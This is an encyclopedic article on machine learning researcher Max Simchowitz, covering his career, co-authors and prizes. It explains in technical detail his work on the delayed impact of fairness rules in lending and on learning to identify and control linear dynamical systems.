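# Max Simchowitz: career and research in machine learning

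## Career, collaborators and honors

Max Simchowitz is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh. He works mostly on the mathematics of learning when one decision changes the situation for the next, such as controlling a machine whose physics the learner does not know beforehand or teaching a robot from human demonstrations. Early in his career, he co-wrote a prize-winning paper on how fairness rules in lending affect borrowers over time.

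In 2019, while Simchowitz was a doctoral student, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* described his subject as machine learning problems "with temporal structure". This structure can arise when the learner chooses which data to collect next as it goes along, or when the environment reacts to what the learner does. Sorting a fixed pile of photographs has neither feature, because the pile stays the same however the sorting goes.

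Some vocabulary makes this exact. The *state* of a system is the set of variables that describe it at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the current state and action produce the next state. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a decision-maker observes to what it does. A robot controller is a policy, and so is a bank's practice of lending to everyone above a certain credit score. Write $x_t$ for the state at step $t$ and $u_t$ for the action. In the simplest case, where the policy sees the whole state and nothing random disturbs the system,

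$$u_t = \pi(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t),$$

with $\pi$ for the policy and $f$ for the dynamics. The output of the second equation goes back into the first, so a mistake at one step carries over into the next. A classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. A robot that opens its gripper too early has to carry on with the cup on the floor.

Most of Simchowitz's papers belong at least partly to *learning theory*, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs and how large its errors can be. Its results are usually bounds. An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm does no worse than some amount, and a lower bound proves that no algorithm can do better than some amount. When the two match, no algorithm can have a better guarantee within the mathematical model the proofs assume. Much of the earlier work assumes linear dynamics, which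 real robots do not have.

### From Princeton to Carnegie Mellon

Simchowitz graduated summa cum laude from Princeton in June 2015 with a bachelor's degree in mathematics. On a homepage written in 2024, he mentions doing undergraduate research there with Sanjeev Arora and David Blei. He did his PhD in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2015 to 2021, jointly advised by Benjamin Recht and Michael I. Jordan. On the same homepage, he credits Elad Hazan of Princeton and Kevin Jamieson, now at the University of Washington, as close mentors from outside Berkeley's faculty.

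His thesis, *Statistical Complexity and Regret in Linear Control* (2021), is about steering systems with linear dynamics when the dynamics are unknown. Engineers use linear control in robotics, aviation and the upkeep of power grids, and they have studied the unknown case for decades. But much of the classical theory describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, which is little help in deciding whether a fixed number of noisy measurements is enough. The first half of the thesis covers system identification, which means estimating a system's parameters from its recorded behavior, and revisits an old belief about how a system's stability affects the amount of data required. The second half covers adaptive control, where the learner must steer the system while still finding out how it works. It measures performance by regret, which is how much worse the learner does over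 time than the best policy of a given class. The thesis ends with a framework that covers both random disturbances and those chosen by an adversary.

During the doctorate Simchowitz held four short research posts back to back. Simchowitz lists them in a CV from October 2024:

- visiting researcher at Princeton, July to August 2019
- research intern at Microsoft Research in New York, September to December 2019
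- visiting researcher at MIT, January to June 2020
- research intern at Microsoft Research in New York again, June to August 2020

From 2021 to 2024 he was a postdoctoral fellow at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. His host was Russ Tedrake, who leads the lab's Robot Locomotion Group and is a vice president for robotics research at the Toyota Research Institute. Between February and April 2024 Simchowitz gave a talk, "Mathematical Foundations for Physical Agents", at nine universities, including CMU. From August to December 2024 he was a research fellow at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, in a program on generalization, or how well a model does on data it did not train on.

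The CMU appointment began in January 2025. MIT's Robot Locomotion Group, in *Group Members*, lists Simchowitz among its former postdocs as "Now faculty at CMU", and the website header above Simchowitz's page for *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* still gave the post as assistant professor in January 2026. Before moving he advertised for PhD students to start in fall 2025. His teaching record up to then was that of a researcher who had not yet had a faculty post: he was a teaching assistant at Berkeley for convex optimization (spring 2018) and introductory machine learning (fall 2018), and he gave a guest lecture at Cornell in 2022 for a course on machine learning in feedback systems. He also sits on the editorial board of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and helped organize a workshop on the theory of reinforcement learning in 2020. (Reinforcement learning trains a policy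 by trial and error, using rewards.)

### Collaborators

Nearly all of Simchowitz's papers are joint work. ML Anthology's *Simchowitz, Max*, an index page of machine learning papers, has 55 entries from 2016 to 2026. Three papers appear twice, in a workshop or reprint version and a main one, so there are about 52 distinct works. Simchowitz is the sole author of only one, a 2020 paper on control under non-random disturbances. Author order does not always show who did what, because several of the theory papers list their authors alphabetically. Simchowitz marks many of these with the letter α in *Publications*.

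Simchowitz's first Berkeley papers, written with Recht, Jordan and Jamieson, are about optimization and adaptive sampling. A 2016 paper with Jason Lee, Jordan and Recht gives conditions under which gradient descent, the step-by-step downhill search used to train most models, almost always settles at a low point rather than a saddle point, where the ground is level but still falls away in some direction. With Jamieson and Recht, Simchowitz studied bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must decide how long to keep trying those that look poor.

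Simchowitz and Jamieson continued to work together after the bandit papers, turning to control. In *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021) studied what an agent has to learn about its environment to complete a particular task, which may be far less than everything. They proved lower bounds on the difficulty of a given task and designed an exploration algorithm around them. Simchowitz also wrote a 2018 paper with Recht, Jordan, Horia Mania and Stephen Tu on system identification, which became the topic of the first half of the thesis.

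Over the same years, Simchowitz worked on fairness with Moritz Hardt, Lydia T. Liu, Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf and others. They published their papers between 2018 and 2020. In the best known, they studied whether a fairness rule imposed on a lender leaves the protected group better or worse off later. The index lists no fairness papers after 2020.

Two other partnerships produced much of Simchowitz's work on control. With Hazan at Princeton, he wrote on systems whose disturbances are not assumed to be random. With Dylan Foster, then at MIT, he studied how much performance is lost when a system is unknown at the outset. In *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (2020), they proved matching upper and lower bounds on this loss for a standard control problem. Simchowitz and Foster wrote together again in 2024 and 2025, on language models and imitation learning.

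At MIT, Simchowitz turned to more physical subjects in Tedrake's group, which builds and programs robots. Simchowitz's papers with its members cover motion planning, simulation and combining policies from a fleet of robots. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh et al., 2022) examined a popular shortcut for training robot policies in simulation. Suh and Simchowitz wrote it with Tedrake and Kaiqing Zhang, a fellow postdoc who now teaches at the University of Maryland. Simchowitz also worked with Abhishek Gupta, another postdoc in the group who is now at the University of Washington, on distribution shift, the problem that arises when a model is used on data unlike its training data.

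Simchowitz has regularly written papers with Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie since 2023. They study behavior cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to copy an expert's recorded actions. Adam Block and Tedrake also co-wrote the first of these papers. The index lists four papers by Simchowitz at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Pfrommer co-wrote two of them, both on robot imitation.

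The other two 2026 papers have less to do with robots. One, with Amrith Setlur, Virginia Smith, Aviral Kumar and others, aims to help language models make good use of extra computing time when they answer a question. The other, with co-authors including Nicholas Boffi, Albert Gu and Zico Kolter, speeds up a class of generative models, which produce new samples resembling their training data. Kolter is a CMU professor and an earlier postdoc in Tedrake's group. Guanya Shi of CMU's Robotics Institute, a co-author on one of the robot papers, has interests very close to Simchowitz's. One of Shi's stated goals is to bridge learning and control theory in a unified framework.

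### Awards and finalist places

Simchowitz shared all of his research paper prizes with co-authors. The table lists winning papers separately from finalists. ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) are two of the main machine learning conferences. RSS (Robotics: Science and Systems) and ICRA (the International Conference on Robotics and Automation) are robotics conferences.

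| Year | Honor | Paper | Co-authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | **Award:** ICML best paper | *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* | Lydia T. Liu, Sarah Dean, Esther Rolf, Moritz Hardt |
| 2019 | **Award:** best paper, NeurIPS Joint Workshop on AI for Social Good | *Balancing Competing Objectives for Welfare-Aware Machine Learning with Imperfect Data* | Esther Rolf, Sarah Dean, Lydia T. Liu, Daniel Björkegren, Moritz Hardt, Joshua Blumenstock |
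| 2022 | **Award:** ICML outstanding paper | *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* | H.J. Terry Suh, Kaiqing Zhang, Russ Tedrake |
| 2023 | **Finalist:** RSS best paper | *Non-Euclidean Motion Planning with Graphs of Geodesically-Convex Sets* | Thomas Cohn, Mark Petersen, Russ Tedrake |
| 2024 | **Finalist:** ICRA best paper | *Constrained Bimanual Planning with Analytic Inverse Kinematics* | Thomas Cohn, Seiji Shaw, Russ Tedrake |

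Judging by the available figures, the 2018 prize was the most selective of the three. ICML named two best papers that year, out of more than 600 accepted according to Synced's *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018). The 2019 award came from a NeurIPS workshop, a smaller event attached to the main conference, and is not a NeurIPS best paper award. The 2022 paper also won another prize, which Simchowitz does not list on the CV. MIT's Robot Locomotion Group reported in *Locomotion Group News* in June 2023 that a technical committee of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, part of an engineers' professional body, had chosen it as best paper of the year.

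Simchowitz has also received individual honors. Princeton gave him a prize for excellence in mathematics in 2015, after earlier prizes for physics and writing. At Berkeley he received a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship (2015 to 2017), the Tong Leong Lim Pre-Doctoral Prize (2017) and a Berkeley Fellowship (2018).

### The Open Philanthropy fellowship and public statements on AI

In May 2019 Simchowitz became one of eight Open Phil AI Fellows, chosen from more than 175 applicants. The funder, the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, recommended about $2,325,000 in PhD support for the class over five years, or roughly $290,000 per fellow if split evenly. Liu, first author on the 2018 fairness paper, was in the same class.

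The grant was part of Open Philanthropy's program on potential risks from advanced AI. The funder said it chose the fellows partly because they wanted to make AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" central to their work. That is the funder's description of all eight fellows, so it does not establish what Simchowitz himself believes. The fellows also had broad freedom to decide which research would be most valuable. Simchowitz's profile in the announcement describes adaptive data collection and reactive environments and does not mention risk, whereas the profile of another fellow, Smitha Milli, mentions making machine learning systems "more value-aligned".

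A search of Simchowitz's CV, his 2024 homepage, the titles of his talks and the wider web found no direct statements by him on AI risk, safety or governance. This finding does not cover the blog and Substack newsletter linked from his website.

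## How fairness rules can affect a group over time

A fairness rule for automated decisions usually concerns a single moment. It might require a bank to approve the same share of applicants from two groups, which a regulator can check on the day the bank decides. That check doesn't show whether the loans later help the group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) used a small mathematical model to study this later effect in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, the paper that earned Simchowitz his first ICML award. They found that common fairness rules sometimes help the group they are meant to protect, and sometimes leave it worse off than it would be if the bank only sought profit.

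### A bank, two groups and a score

The model has two groups, A and B, with A the disadvantaged one. Everyone has a credit score $x$, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. The bank's policy sets the probability of lending to a person in a given group with a given score. A borrower who repays earns the bank a profit and gains points of credit score. A borrower who defaults costs the bank money and loses points. Lending therefore changes the population that the bank lends to, and the authors measure that change by the group's mean score:

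$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x p_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

Here $p_j(x)$ is the share of group $j$ with score $x$, $\tau_j(x)$ is the probability that the bank lends to such a person, and $\Delta(x)$ is a borrower's expected change in score. If a borrower repays with probability $\rho(x)$, then $\Delta(x) = c_+\rho(x) + c_-(1-\rho(x))$, where $c_+$ is the gain from repaying and $c_-$, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting.

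Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to everyone it expects to profit from. *Demographic parity* requires it to accept the same share of each group, called the selection rate. *Equal opportunity*, a rule that co-author Hardt had helped introduce in 2016, requires equal selection rates among those in each group who would succeed, which here means repay the loan. The bank cannot know in advance who would repay, but it can calculate the expected shares from the scores. Under either rule, it makes as much profit as the rule allows, generally by setting a different cutoff score for each group. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* notes that such cutoffs may face legal challenges.

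In this model, a person's chance of repaying depends only on a single score, whichever group they belong to. Liu and colleagues offer college admissions as another application, but they concede that one score may leave out too much about a student and that several might work better.

### An invented example

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points, while a default costs the bank 4 units and lowers the score by 150 points. The bank breaks even on a borrower who repays with probability 0.8, and the borrower breaks even at two thirds. Group A makes up 22% of the population, and 20% of its members repay with probability 0.9, 30% with probability 0.7 and 50% with probability 0.5. Everyone in group B repays with probability 0.9. On average, a loan raises the score of a 0.9 borrower by 52.5 points and that of a 0.7 borrower by 7.5, but lowers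 that of a 0.5 borrower by 37.5.

| Policy | Share of A with loans | Share of B with loans | Mean score change in A | Bank profit per 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit maximization | 20% | 100% | +10.5 | 412 |
| Equal opportunity | 50% | 61% | +12.75 | 227 |
| Demographic parity | 100% | 100% | −6 | 214 |

A profit-maximizing bank lends only to the 0.9 borrowers in A. Equal opportunity leads it to lend to the 0.7 borrowers too, who lose it money but gain a little themselves. It then lends to 61% of the people in A who would repay, so it may lend to only 61% of B. It could lend to everyone in both groups, but it would lose slightly more on the 0.5 borrowers than it would earn from the rest of B.

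Under demographic parity, refusing half of A would mean refusing half of B, where the bank makes its profit, so the bank instead lends to everybody and A's mean score falls.

The results depend heavily on the size of group A. If A were 15% of the population, the bank would have so little to lose on A that it would also lend to everyone under equal opportunity, with the same 6-point fall. If A were 30%, the bank would stop at the 0.7 borrowers under both rules.

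Liu and colleagues draw this as an *outcome curve*, which plots the group's mean score change against its selection rate. In the example, the curve climbs to +10.5 at a selection rate of 20%, peaks at +12.75 at 50%, crosses zero at 84% and ends at −6. Its slope decreases throughout because the bank lends to the highest scorers first, so each further loan does less good than the one before. A policy causes *active harm* if the group's mean score falls. It causes *relative harm* if the mean ends up lower than under profit maximization, even if the mean rises. Lending to 70% of group A would raise its mean by 5.25 points, which would be relative harm but not active harm.

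The model leaves rejected applicants' scores unchanged, so they add nothing to these sums. The authors say that a refusal can lower a real credit score, but only slightly compared with a default, and that wrongful rejections still show up in the model as a widening gap between the groups. They also give a version of the model with a separate term for rejected people. Their results hold in that version if the advantage of a loan over a rejection grows with the score and profit maximization still does not lower the group's mean. In the invented example, the second condition would fail for A if each rejection lowered the applicant's score by more than about 13 points. Above about 21 points, A would do better under demographic parity than under profit maximization.

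### When a rule helps and when it harms

The paper's theorems apply well beyond a single numerical example. The authors assume that every loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's expected score. Under this assumption, a bank that maximizes profit with no fairness rule cannot cause active harm, because the sum for $\Delta\mu$ has no negative terms. The authors defend the assumption by pointing out that a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when one repays, so it needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does.

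Either fairness rule can leave A better off than profit maximization would if A's share of the population falls in a suitable range. Either can also cause active harm if A is small enough. Under demographic parity, this happens when lending to A at the rate the bank would choose for B would lower A's mean score. The condition for equal opportunity is similar, but it matches lending rates only among people who would repay.

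The authors found that demographic parity harms A and equal opportunity helps it in some settings, while the reverse is true in others. They also proved that equal opportunity is safer for A when three conditions hold: the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's is lower, the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone in A who scores above the group's average would not hurt the group.

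Equal opportunity can even make the bank lend less to A than it would with no rule. In another invented example, A is still 22% of the population and the bank's payoffs are unchanged, but 30% of A repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, while B splits evenly between 0.9 and 0.7. A profit-maximizing bank lends to 30% of A and 50% of B. This already reaches a larger share of the repayers in A than in B, so equalizing those shares cuts lending in A to about 21%. The cause is the wide gap in repayment probabilities within A. Demographic parity cannot have this effect if the bank would otherwise select a smaller share of A than of B.

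These results assume that the bank reads the scores correctly. If it systematically underestimates A's scores, it lends too little to A under profit maximization and demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. A rule that increases lending to A can then help the group in more cases, so this kind of error strengthens the case for fairness rules.

### Credit scores from 2003

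Liu and colleagues then ran the model on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers, who made up 18% and 82% of the population. Borrowers counted as defaulting if they left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers took the score distributions and repayment rates from the data and chose the other values themselves. They assumed that repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points, that defaulting lowers it by 150, and that a default costs the bank either 4 or 10 times what a repayment earns it.

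When the bank's loss on a default was 4 times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity led it to lend too much, and the Black group's mean score fell. Profit maximization and equal opportunity had similar effects on that group, and neither caused active harm. At a ratio of 10 to 1, no policy caused active harm. A bank facing that ratio needs a repayment probability of about 91%, so it turns away many people who would gain from a loan, and the authors suggest that fairness rules may do more good there. The simulation is evidence that active harm can occur with a realistic spread of scores, but it doesn't show whether any actual lender's fairness rule did harm, because the result depends on a ratio the authors chose.

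### Aiming at the outcome directly

If the goal is to raise A's scores, the bank could pursue that directly. "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proposes maximizing $\Delta\mu_A$ subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. Under the best policy, the bank lends from the top score down until A's mean stops rising or the bank reaches its limit. In the first invented example, with a generous enough limit, the bank would lend to 50% of A, as under equal opportunity, but could keep lending to all of B. A would gain the same 12.75 points, and the bank would make 379 per 1,000 people instead of 227.

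The proposal requires knowing $\Delta(x)$. Liu and colleagues accept this, and say the proposal's value to regulators depends on how accurate the outcome model is. They add that some rival methods require knowing how race or gender causally affects other variables, which they consider more delicate to model than what happens after a loan.

In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) presented ELF, an algorithm that does not need a known outcome model. It learns from records of what happened to people after an earlier model's decisions, such as applicants' savings rates two years later. ELF weights each record by how likely the new model is to make the recorded decision, relative to the old model. It chooses a candidate model using one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test does not show, at a confidence level the user sets, that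 the candidate meets the long-term target, ELF returns no model. The guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the records began, which the researchers admit is a strained assumption when outcomes take years to arrive. The earlier model must also have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make, a condition that fails if, for example, a bank has always applied a strict cutoff and so has no records of loans below it.

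### More than one round of lending

The 2018 paper models a single round of lending. It gives two reasons for this choice. Designers usually know when they will next evaluate a system and perhaps redesign it, and over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank's choices. The paper also notes that nothing in the mathematics prevents applying the model over repeated rounds.

Jabbari and Wang (2026) did repeat it in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*. They call people like the 0.7 borrowers "investment candidates" because the bank loses money on them but their scores rise. They define fairness as a cap on the gap between the groups' mean scores after lending. In a single round, a tight cap can cost the bank nearly all its profit, even if the two groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, simple policies that invest in raising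 scores can close the gap at a low cost, because some of today's 0.7 borrowers become 0.9 borrowers and the bank then profits from them.

People may also respond to how a lender treats them. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulator in which members of a group gradually stop applying if the lender keeps rejecting that group. A lender trained for equal opportunity met the requirement early and then behaved like a pure profit-maximizer. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. A lender trained to equalize the groups' wealth closed the gap while keeping two thirds of the maximum profit. But a default in this simulator leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so lending too much cannot hurt borrowers. That removes the cause of active harm in the 2018 model and makes the good result for equalizing wealth less convincing.

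Lenders also see repayment only from the people they approve. In the simulations in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), ordinary fairness-aware algorithms could not correct unfairness across the whole population because of this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, reinterprets the 2018 model as an example. It also cites findings that a model can be fair in training and become unfair once in use.

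### What a score means in each group

The 2018 model assumes that a given score implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. The 2003 credit scores did not quite fit this assumption, so the simulation let repayment rates differ by group. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) examines when unconstrained learning produces scores that meet the assumption. Unconstrained learning means training a model to make its average prediction error small, with no fairness requirement.

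A score is *calibrated* by group if, of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% repay in every group. For a score $f$, the average departure from calibration is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{L(f)-L^*}{\kappa}},$$

where $L(f)$ is the score's average error, $L^*$ is the error of the best possible predictor that also knows each person's group, and $\kappa$ is a constant that equals 1 for squared error. So a model that predicts nearly as well as possible is nearly calibrated. The authors also proved that the square root is unavoidable in the worst case.

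The same accuracy conflicts with other kinds of fairness. *Separation* requires that people with the same outcome get similar scores regardless of group. Suppose the bank in the first invented example scored everyone by their true probability of repaying. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but people who would repay would average 0.68 in A and 0.9 in B. The authors proved that any accurate score must leave such a gap when the groups' overall repayment rates differ and perfect prediction is impossible.

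They tested this on census records of 48,842 people and court records of 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida. On the census data, a standard model was nearly calibrated by race and by gender, even without using either as an input. More training data reduced the departure from calibration but not from separation.

This result bears on a 2016 dispute in which journalists at ProPublica reported that a score for predicting reoffending had different false positive rates for Black and white defendants, and the organization behind the score replied that it was calibrated by race. If ordinary training roughly produces calibration anyway, that reply is a weak defense, because calibration is enough only for someone already comfortable with unconstrained learning in that setting. The result depends on a flexible enough model, enough data, and features from which the model can roughly infer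 the group.

### Putting a weight on welfare

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, returned to the idea of pursuing good outcomes directly. They give each person two predicted scores, one for the profit $p$ from selecting them and one for the resulting change in welfare $w$. The policy selects everyone for whom

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,w \ge 0,$$

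and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much welfare counts. Prediction errors make the policy worse, but by no more than the average error in each score, weighted in the same way.

One experiment on 39,817 YouTube videos used popularity as a proxy for profit and a low predicted chance of promoting a conspiracy theory as a proxy for quality. Starting from the policy that maximized engagement, reducing engagement by 0.1% allowed average quality to rise by 1.1%. With $\alpha$ already at 0.8, raising quality a further 0.3% reduced engagement by 5.2%. Another experiment, on which abalone to harvest, showed that the method can fail when the data is bad. Models trained on 33 animals still gave a useful trade-off between profit and sustainability, but when they were trained on only 16, giving weight to sustainability made sustainability worse.

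Rolf and colleagues also proved that demographic parity amounts to giving everyone in the disadvantaged group a welfare score of zero or more and everyone in the other group a score of zero or less. This helps explain the harm in the 2018 model, because under such scores a loan to a 0.5 borrower in A never counts as a loss, even though that person loses 37.5 points on average. They admit that their approach moves much of the difficulty into defining and predicting welfare.

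### When a fairer policy also suits the lender

Most of this work treats fairness as a cost to the lender. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) found conditions under which that cost disappears once the policy has changed the population. In their model, the lender gives fairness a weight between 0 and 1 and picks the best policy for that weight using existing data. They then compare the policies on the population each one produces, with score changes adapted from the 2018 model. A low weight is a poor choice if some higher weight ends up at least as good on both the lender's costs and fairness, and better on one of them.

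The argument depends on applicants near the lender's break-even point, whom the lender can accept today at no cost on average. Those who repay get higher scores and return as profitable customers, while those who default get lower scores and the lender can reject them next time. So if rejecting applicants costs the lender nothing and repayment raises scores, giving fairness a small weight is better than giving it none, provided that fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group. If fairness means shrinking the gap between groups, the lender may also reject more people from the better-off group, and those losses can cancel the gain.

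This was tested on the 2003 credit data, with Black borrowers making up 12% of the sample. Repayment added 75 points to a borrower's credit score, default subtracted 150 and rejection subtracted 50. When fairness meant helping the worse-off group, any weight on fairness below about 0.19 was a poor choice. At that weight, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 580, compared with 655 under profit maximization, and the cutoff for white applicants did not change. When fairness meant shrinking the gap between the groups, the lender did best by putting no weight on fairness.

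In these tests, Valdrighi and colleagues measured harm to borrowers by rejection rates, so a "fairer" policy could still lower people's scores. If the lender's cutoff is stricter than the borrower's break-even point, as the 2018 paper assumed, lowering it slightly admits people who gain on average. To see what could go wrong otherwise, Valdrighi and colleagues ran a case in which repayment added nothing to a borrower's score and default still lowered it by 150 points. A lender that judged itself by accuracy improved as it accepted more Black applicants, because defaulting lowered some applicants' scores and the lender could then correctly reject them. A lender that counted only the profits and losses on its own loans did not improve this way.

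## Learning to control physical systems

An engineer with a new drone often has no formula for how it will respond to commands, unlike the bank in the lending model, which knew how a loan would change a borrower's score. The engineer has to learn the drone's dynamics by flying it and recording what happens. Simchowitz and his co-authors have studied how much data this takes, how much performance is lost by learning while also controlling the machine, and when a simulator's derivatives help to train a controller.

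### Estimating a system from one recording

In the simplest version, nobody steers. The state $x_t$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and at each step

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + w_t,$$

where $A$ is an unknown matrix and $w_t$ is random noise. The engineer watches a single run of $T$ steps and estimates $A$ by least squares, which means choosing the matrix that best predicts each state from the one before:

$$\hat A = \arg\min_A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_{t+1} - A x_t \rVert^2.$$

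The method is old and easy to compute, but it is hard to prove how far $\hat A$ can be from $A$ after a finite number of steps. Textbook proofs for least squares assume independent data points, whereas here every state depends on all the earlier noise.

Earlier proofs usually dealt with this through the system's *mixing time*, which is roughly how long the influence of its past takes to fade. States far enough apart in time are nearly independent, so a proof can treat them as if they were independent. But in some systems that influence fades slowly. In a one-dimensional system, $A$ is a single number $a$. If $a = 0.5$, a shock fades to below 1% of its size in 7 steps, but if $a = 0.9$ it takes 44. If a proof counted only states that far apart, a run of 1,000 steps would provide about 140 data points in the first case and about 23 in the second. At $a = 1$ shocks never fade, and the argument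 gives no guarantee.

Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, showed that this gets the direction wrong. When shocks fade slowly, they pile up and make the states larger, while the fresh noise at each step stays the same size. The signal is then stronger relative to the noise, and $a$ is easier to estimate. For large samples, the standard error in one dimension is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-a^2}{T}}.$$

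At $T = 1{,}000$ this is about 0.027 for $a = 0.5$ and 0.014 for $a = 0.9$. The faster-fading system, $a = 0.5$, would need almost four times as much data to reach the same precision. The size of the noise does not appear in the formula because larger noise makes the states larger by the same factor.

In higher dimensions, the guarantee for a stable system and a long enough run is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

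$$\lVert \hat A - A \rVert \le C\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(d/\delta)}{T\,\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma)}}, \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{s=0}^{\infty} A^s (A^s)^\top,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The quantity $\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma)$ measures how much the noise builds up in the direction where it builds up least. If a system has two separate parts, one with $a = 0.9$ and one with $a = 0.5$, the second part sets the bound.

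The proof avoids relying on mixing by dividing the run into blocks. Whatever happened before a block began, the fresh noise inside it gives the state a fixed minimum chance of being large in any direction. Over many blocks, this guarantees enough signal without requiring independence. Simchowitz and colleagues then bound the noise relative to the size of the states, because bounding the two separately would again make the result worse for systems that mix slowly.

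They also proved a lower bound for systems that rotate and shrink the state, showing that no estimator can beat least squares on these by more than logarithmic factors, except very close to the edge of stability, where a gap of roughly $\sqrt{d}$ remains between the bounds. The matrix result doesn't cover systems in which shocks grow over time, and it requires seeing the whole state.

A system that is easier to estimate is not necessarily easier to control. At $a = 0.9$ the system is 0.1 away from instability, which is about 7 standard errors after 1,000 steps. At $a = 0.5$ the estimate is less precise, but the distance is about 18 standard errors.

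Later researchers have extended the result, sometimes with weaker guarantees. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) gives similar guarantees for systems whose next state depends on several earlier ones. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) examines when least squares with random inputs also works for certain nonlinear systems. Yang and Shin (2026), in *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, allow noise with occasional extreme shocks. If the noise has a finite fourth moment, their bound shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. But their proof relies on mixing, and the bound gets looser as the system gets less stable. They found no earlier work that combined plain least squares, a single run and such noise, so it is still unclear whether slow systems are also easier to learn in that setting.

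### Controlling a system while learning it

Now let the learner act. The dynamics become $x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$, where both $A$ and $B$ are unknown and $u_t$ is the learner's action. Each step costs

$$x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t,$$

with $Q$ and $R$ known. For a hovering drone, the first term would penalize drifting away from the target and the second would penalize using power. Engineers call this problem the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. If $A$ and $B$ were known, a standard equation would give the best controller, which has the form $u_t = Kx_t$. Regret here is the learner's total cost over $T$ steps minus $T$ times that controller's average cost per step.

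The algorithm that Simchowitz and Foster analyzed is simple:

1. Run a controller that is known to keep the system stable, adding random noise to its actions, until a test shows that the estimates of $A$ and $B$ are good enough.
2. Estimate $A$ and $B$ by least squares from the latest stretch of data.
3. Compute the controller that would be best if those estimates were exactly right. This is called *certainty equivalence*.
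4. Use that controller for a stretch twice as long as the last one, again with added noise, but less of it. Then go back to step 2.

The "naive exploration" in the paper's title is the added noise, which is chosen without regard to which experiments would be most informative. This works very poorly in some other reinforcement learning problems, so one might expect a cleverer method to do better here.

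A learner must explore to some extent, because always playing $u_t = Kx_t$ reveals only the combination $A + BK$, not $A$ and $B$ separately. Suppose that $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and both cost weights are 1. The best controller is $K = -0.618$, and under it the state follows $x_{t+1} = 0.382\,x_t + w_t$. A system with $a = 1.309$ and $b = 1.5$ would behave identically under this controller, so a learner that never deviates from it cannot tell which system it has, even though the second system's best controller is $K = -0.683$.

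The size of the noise involves a trade-off. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d_u$ inputs adds a cost of about $d_u\sigma^2$ per step, or $d_u\sigma^2T$ in total. Less noise makes the estimates worse. The extra cost of a slightly wrong controller is proportional to the squared estimation error, which comes to about $d_xd_u/(\sigma^2T)$ per step for $d_x$ state variables, or $d_xd_u/\sigma^2$ in total. The two totals are equal when $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d_x/T}$, and the regret is then about

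$$\sqrt{d_u^2\, d_x\, T}.$$

This is the upper bound, leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as $T$ grows. If the run is four times as long, the bound on total regret doubles, so the bound on average regret per step halves. Doubling the number of inputs doubles the total bound, while doubling the number of state variables raises it by about 41%. An earlier guarantee by Mania and others for a similar algorithm had $(d_x+d_u)^3$ in place of $d_u^2d_x$. With 20 state variables and 2 inputs, the factor multiplying $\sqrt T$ falls from about 103 to about 9.

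The lower bound has the same form. For any algorithm and any system that meets a nondegeneracy condition, there is a nearby system on which the algorithm's expected regret is at least of order $\sqrt{d_u^2d_xT}$. This settled the open question of whether regret could grow as slowly as a power of $\log T$. Some researchers had conjectured that it could, because the cost curves upward around the best controller, which is enough for logarithmic regret in many simpler problems.

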